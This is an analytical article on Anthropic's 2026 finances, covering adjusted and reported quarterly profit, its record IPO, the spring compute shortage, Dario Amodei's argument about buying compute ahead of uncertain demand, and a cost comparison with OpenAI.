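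The company was more confident by September, when it told shareholders to expect positive adjusted operating income for a second straight quarter, according to Dina, citing the Financial Times and CNBC. In October it repeated that the third quarter had been profitable on an adjusted basis, and both statements were correct.

The September reports also left out the loss. When they appeared, the quarter had about two weeks left, and Anthropic must already have known that it was buying a lot of expensive short-term compute. Adjusted profit includes that cost but excludes the donation charge. Investors who had only the adjusted result could not have known that the reported one was negative. According to Dina, Bloomberg described the excluded costs as exceptional or one-time items, which fits the donation charge better than stock-based pay.

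### The share sale and the fourth quarter

Anthropic amended the prospectus again on November 10, adding a price range of $70 to $78 a share. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, notes that even the top of the range was well short of the $2 trillion valuation some people had suggested weeks earlier. The amendment also raised total commitments slightly, to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

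The company sold its shares for $83 each, above the price range. They opened at $111.50 on November 19 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). If $78 a share meant a valuation of $1.4 trillion, $97 meant about $1.7 trillion.

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the company raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in a first public share sale. Investors had known about the third-quarter loss for more than two weeks, so it didn't deter them, though the share price reflects expectations for many years rather than one quarter.

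Anthropic gave no forecast for the fourth quarter in the November 10 amendment, but it reported a run-rate of $81 billion as of October 31. Ehsan calculated that this was about $10 billion higher than a month earlier. The run-rate had risen by no more than about $6 billion in August and September combined, so growth picked up in October. Anthropic warned that run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply, and that holidays could affect usage.

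If revenue held steady at an annual rate of $81 billion, the fourth quarter would bring in about $20.3 billion, 19 percent more than the third. To report an operating profit for all of 2026, Anthropic would need to earn more than $1.26 billion in that quarter, so its operating costs could not exceed about $19 billion. That is at most 22 percent more than the third quarter's $15.6 billion, which excludes the donation charge, and costs had risen by 47 percent in the third quarter. Anthropic would therefore need faster revenue growth or much slower cost growth to report a profit for the year.

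## Why profit came before the 2028 guidance

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic expected to break even in 2028. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 because demand for Claude grew much faster than the company had planned for when it ordered its compute. Dario Amodei has argued that AI labs usually become profitable this way.

### What Anthropic told investors in 2025

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic Is on Track to Turn a Profit Much Faster Than OpenAI* reported that Anthropic expected to break even for the first time in 2028. The date came from documents that the company had given investors that summer. The Journal used Anthropic's base case rather than its more optimistic forecasts. In that case, Anthropic would burn almost $3 billion of cash in 2025 on sales of $4.2 billion, and its cash burn would fall to about a third of revenue in 2026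 and 9 percent in 2027.

The Journal didn't define "break even". Its headline refers to profit, but its yearly figures for Anthropic are for cash. Analytics Drift describes the guidance as full-year profitability, which is the natural reading, since the other figures are also annual. Neither account specifies whether the profit would be after stock-based pay. The guidance didn't rule out a profitable quarter before 2028.

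Anthropic's optimistic forecast was $70 billion in revenue in 2028, according to The Information's *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow in 2028* (2025). According to The Information's summary of that report, the company expected positive cash flow as soon as 2027. In early 2026, Anthropic raised its revenue forecasts to as much as $18 billion for 2026, a 20 percent increase, and $55 billion for 2027, but delayed its expected date for positive cash flow to 2028. The Information's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* (2026) attributes the delay to costs growing faster than revenue.

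TechCrunch's *Anthropic expects B2B demand to boost revenue to $70B in 2028* (2025) gives a higher target for 2026, $20 billion to $26 billion, but that is a run-rate. If the run-rate had risen in a straight line from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to that target a year later, revenue for the year would have been $14.5 billion to $17.5 billion, so the two sets of forecasts are consistent.

### How far the results have overtaken the guidance

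| | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | about $15 billion, later up to $18 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months |
| Cash flow in 2026 | burn of about a third of revenue | $3.45 billion of free cash flow in the first half |
| Break-even | 2028 | over nine months, a reported operating loss of $1.26 billion and an adjusted operating profit of about $4.1 billion |

Anthropic's revenue is about a year ahead of its forecast. If the run-rate stays at October's $81 billion, revenue for 2026 will be about $53.5 billion, close to the $55 billion the company had forecast for 2027.

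Profit is less clearly ahead of the guidance. The second quarter's reported profit offset only 58 percent of the first quarter's loss, and Anthropic reported another loss in the third quarter, so whether it reports a profit for the year depends on the fourth. If the 2028 guidance referred to adjusted profit, Anthropic is likely to beat it by two years, since it would have to lose more than $4.1 billion in the fourth quarter to miss an adjusted profit for 2026.

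Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviewed Amodei in February 2026, described Anthropic's plan as being profitable "starting in 2028", which implies staying profitable afterwards. A profitable 2026 would not mean Anthropic had reached that goal early if it then lost money in 2027.

### Ordering compute before demand is known

In December 2025, Amodei said that AI companies faced a "real dilemma", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). They have to pay for data centres that can take years to set up, without knowing how quickly AI will become valuable to customers. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025) reports that he called this the "cone of uncertainty". He didn't know whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, but he already had to decide how much compute to buy for 2027. If Anthropic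 bought too little, it would lose customers to competitors, and if it bought too much, it could go bankrupt. His figures for earlier years suggest that he meant run-rate revenue, in which case both figures for 2026 turned out to be too low.

He gave Patel a more extreme example. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He said that if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year expecting this, and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion. Fortune (2026) summarized this as a warning that even a slight miscalculation could bankrupt the company.

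Anthropic had therefore bought enough compute for strong growth, but not for tenfold growth. Buying too much compute is a more serious mistake than buying too little, since a company can recover from lost sales but perhaps not from bankruptcy. A cautious lab will lean towards buying too little, which makes both shortages and early profits more likely.

#### The same compute at three levels of demand

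Amodei told Patel that profitability happens "when you underestimated the amount of demand", and losses happen when you overestimated it. In his example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training, leaving a $50 billion profit.

A smaller invented example shows what happens when demand differs from the plan. A lab has ordered $10 billion of compute for the year and has $4 billion of other costs. As before, each dollar of compute used on customers brings in $3 of revenue. The lab plans to split the compute evenly between customers and research, including training, and won't let research compute fall below $2 billion.

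| | Demand below plan | Demand as planned | Demand above plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers want to buy | $9 billion | $15 billion | $27 billion |
| Compute used for customers | $3 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion |
| Compute left for research | $7 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Revenue | $9 billion | $15 billion | $24 billion |
| Sales turned away | none | none | $3 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | $1.11 | $0.67 | $0.42 |
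| Operating result | loss of $5 billion | profit of $1 billion | profit of $10 billion |

In every case, the lab spends $14 billion and its chips and models are equally efficient. When demand is high, it makes the most money but turns customers away and does the least research, which could leave it with a weaker model the following year.

A lab that is short of compute can buy more at a higher price. To make the missing $3 billion of sales, this one needs capacity that would cost $1 billion under a long contract, or $1.25 billion at a 25 percent premium. Restoring research to the planned $5 billion would cost another $3.75 billion and bring in no revenue that year. If the lab did both, its profit would fall from $10 billion to $8 billion.

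#### Patel's objections

Patel asked whether Anthropic was predicting a profit because it was systematically underinvesting in compute. Amodei denied this, saying demand was hard to predict and the 2028 date was the company's best attempt at a forecast. "We could be profitable in 2026 if the revenue grows fast enough," he added, three months before the Journal reported the second-quarter forecast.

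Patel also objected that the share of compute used for research isn't fixed. If AI is improving quickly, a lab could spend more on research and give up the profit. Amodei answered that research has diminishing returns. Raising its share from 50 to 70 percent gives researchers only 1.4 times as much compute, and the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. Diminishing returns are a good reason not to spend everything on research, but they don't show that half is the right amount. Amodei called the 50 percent a stylized number.

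He had a second explanation for why labs lose money, which applies even if they predict demand perfectly. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion of revenue the next year and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But if the lab spends $10 billion training its successor in that second year, the company loses $7 billion that year. The losses continue for as long as training budgets grow this fast.

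### The shortage in spring 2026

At Anthropic's developer conference on May 6, Amodei said the company had tried to plan for tenfold annual growth. "And yet we saw 80x," VentureBeat quoted him as saying, and he blamed this for the company's difficulties with compute. A fuller transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* shows that tenfold was the top of the planned range, which started at very little growth.

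The 80-fold figure is an annualized rate, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, despite the headline. Revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year, and Anthropic's run-rate did roughly triple, from about $10 billion at New Year to $30 billion in early April. At a tenfold annual pace, the top of the range Anthropic had planned for, the run-rate would have reached about $18 billion by then, so the actual figure was about two thirds higher. It had also passed the $20 billion to $26 billion target for the whole of 2026.

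Customers noticed the shortage through usage limits. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude Code users had complained for months about increasingly strict limits, and that Pro and Max subscribers could use less at peak hours. When Anthropic announced that it would rent SpaceX's Colossus 1, it ended the peak-hour reductions and doubled the five-hour limits on the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. It also substantially raised the limits for metered use of its Opus models, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*. The timing is strong evidence of a shortage, because Anthropic lifted the peak-hour restriction as soon as it had found more chips, and a company with idle chips has little reason to restrict use at the busiest hours.

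That spring, users complained not only about the lack of compute but also that Claude Code had become worse, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. In late April, Anthropic admitted that three bugs had affected the product since March 4 and that its internal tests had missed them. The Pragmatic Engineer asked whether the company had made Claude worse because of its capacity problems, and noted that removing Claude Code from cheap plans could look like rationing. Both suggestions are speculation. The bugs are enough to explain the drop in quality, but they don't explain the stricter limits.

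A subscriber who reaches a usage limit still pays the same monthly fee, but a metered customer who reaches one stops paying for tokens. Limits on subscribers therefore save Anthropic compute without losing revenue, unless the subscribers cancel. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, so the compute shortage may well have reduced its sales in its first profitable quarter.

### A sound business or too little compute

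In July, Brookhart, Huang and Dylan Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, attributed Anthropic's profit to a "superior business model and margins". They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that builds its own estimates of AI companies' finances. They expected Anthropic to use this advantage to invest in new models and extend its lead over OpenAI. Anthropic's third-quarter profit was over $1 billion, as they had forecast, on the adjusted measure but not on the reported one.

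A more sceptical interpretation is that Anthropic made a profit because it hadn't yet bought the compute that its growth required. If so, the profit should shrink or disappear as the company buys that compute.

A shortage can produce a profit only if each sale has a good margin. If the lab in the example earned only $1.20 per dollar of compute used on customers, instead of $3, it would take in $9.6 billion and lose $4.4 billion even at the highest level of demand. Anthropic's second-quarter profit is therefore evidence that it sells Claude for much more than it costs to run.

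A compute shortage can also raise profit for a while if it limits research, but it lowers profit if it limits service to customers, because the company turns away sales that would have more than paid for the chips. By the rough estimate in the section on compute, Anthropic's quarterly spending on training and research had nearly tripled since 2025, and customers' share of compute had risen little, if at all. So there is little sign that serving customers crowded out research, though Anthropic may have wanted to do much more of it.

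The reported profit was still small enough to depend on when Anthropic bought compute. It equaled 18 percent of the quarter's compute bill, so Anthropic would have reported a loss if it had bought a fifth more compute and used it all for research. Its compute bill rose by 77 percent the following quarter.

That third quarter is the best test so far, and it supports SemiAnalysis's view. Anthropic bought far more compute, some of it at high short-term prices, and would still have made a profit on either measure without the donation charge. But it was buying at short notice because it still lacked enough capacity, so the quarter doesn't show what will happen to profit when supply catches up with demand.

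Anthropic's margins made a profit possible. The profit came in 2026 in large part because of the shortage, as demand rose faster than the company could add costs.

Amodei and Dwarkesh Patel also disagreed about whether those margins can last. Amodei compared AI with cloud computing, where high entry costs leave only three or four large companies. He expects a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and prices stay above cost. Patel replied that a lab's margin depends on how good the alternative is, and that advances in AI spread quickly between labs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's price cuts in the summer support Patel's point, though they were too small to remove Anthropic's margin.

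### OpenAI's path to profit

OpenAI has taken the opposite risk. In the documents the Journal reported on in 2025, OpenAI forecast an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, roughly three quarters of that year's revenue, and a profit in 2030. It planned to burn about 14 times as much cash as Anthropic before then, and to spend almost $100 billion on backup data-centre capacity in case demand exceeded its forecasts.

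Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the plan by arguing that having too little computing power was a greater and more likely risk than having too much (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). The following month, Amodei told Fortune, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*).

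OpenAI's spending plans have grown since then. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that the $856 billion figure also covers infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a change in definition. Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its forecast of cash burn from 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Spending can rise while cash burn falls because OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction.

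OpenAI then raised its forecast of 2026 cash burn to $45 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that the new figure is about 80 percent higher than OpenAI's earlier forecast, and that the company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 while revenue triples from $35 billion to $105 billion. Cash burn would be 129 percent of revenue in 2026, compared with the 57 percent OpenAI forecast in 2025, and would fall to 38 percent in 2027. OpenAI doesn't expect positive cash flow until 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

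Dina also gives OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and operating loss, which allow a direct comparison:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating costs, including stock-based pay | $17.5 billion | about $23.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue | $1.03 | about $2.35 |

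OpenAI lost about $12.9 billion more than Anthropic. Its decision to spend more explains slightly less than half of the gap, about $6 billion, and its lower revenue explains the remaining $7 billion or so. The split is approximate because the two companies record sales through partners differently.

According to the Journal, Anthropic concentrated on corporate customers, who supplied about 80 percent of its revenue in 2025, and avoided image and video generation, which takes much more compute. OpenAI spent money on video, a web browser and a hardware device, and set aside far more compute for research.

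Amodei's explanation that labs lose money when they overestimate demand doesn't fit OpenAI well. An OpenAI spokesman told the Journal in 2025 that demand for AI exceeded the available compute. OpenAI was losing money while short of compute, which is closer to Amodei's other explanation, that labs lose money while they scale up training. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at the time that the company had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to. The Decoder's figures give some reason to doubt her, since OpenAI's adjusted gross margin had fallen to 33 percent, against a target of 46 percent.

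Anthropic's plans have since moved closer to OpenAI's. Its commitments now include about $448 billion of payments through 2030, just over half of the $856 billion in OpenAI's July plan, although Anthropic's figure counts signed contracts and OpenAI's counts planned spending. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need still more compute. The company is again buying years ahead of demand, but on a much larger scale than in the plans that left it short of compute in spring 2026.
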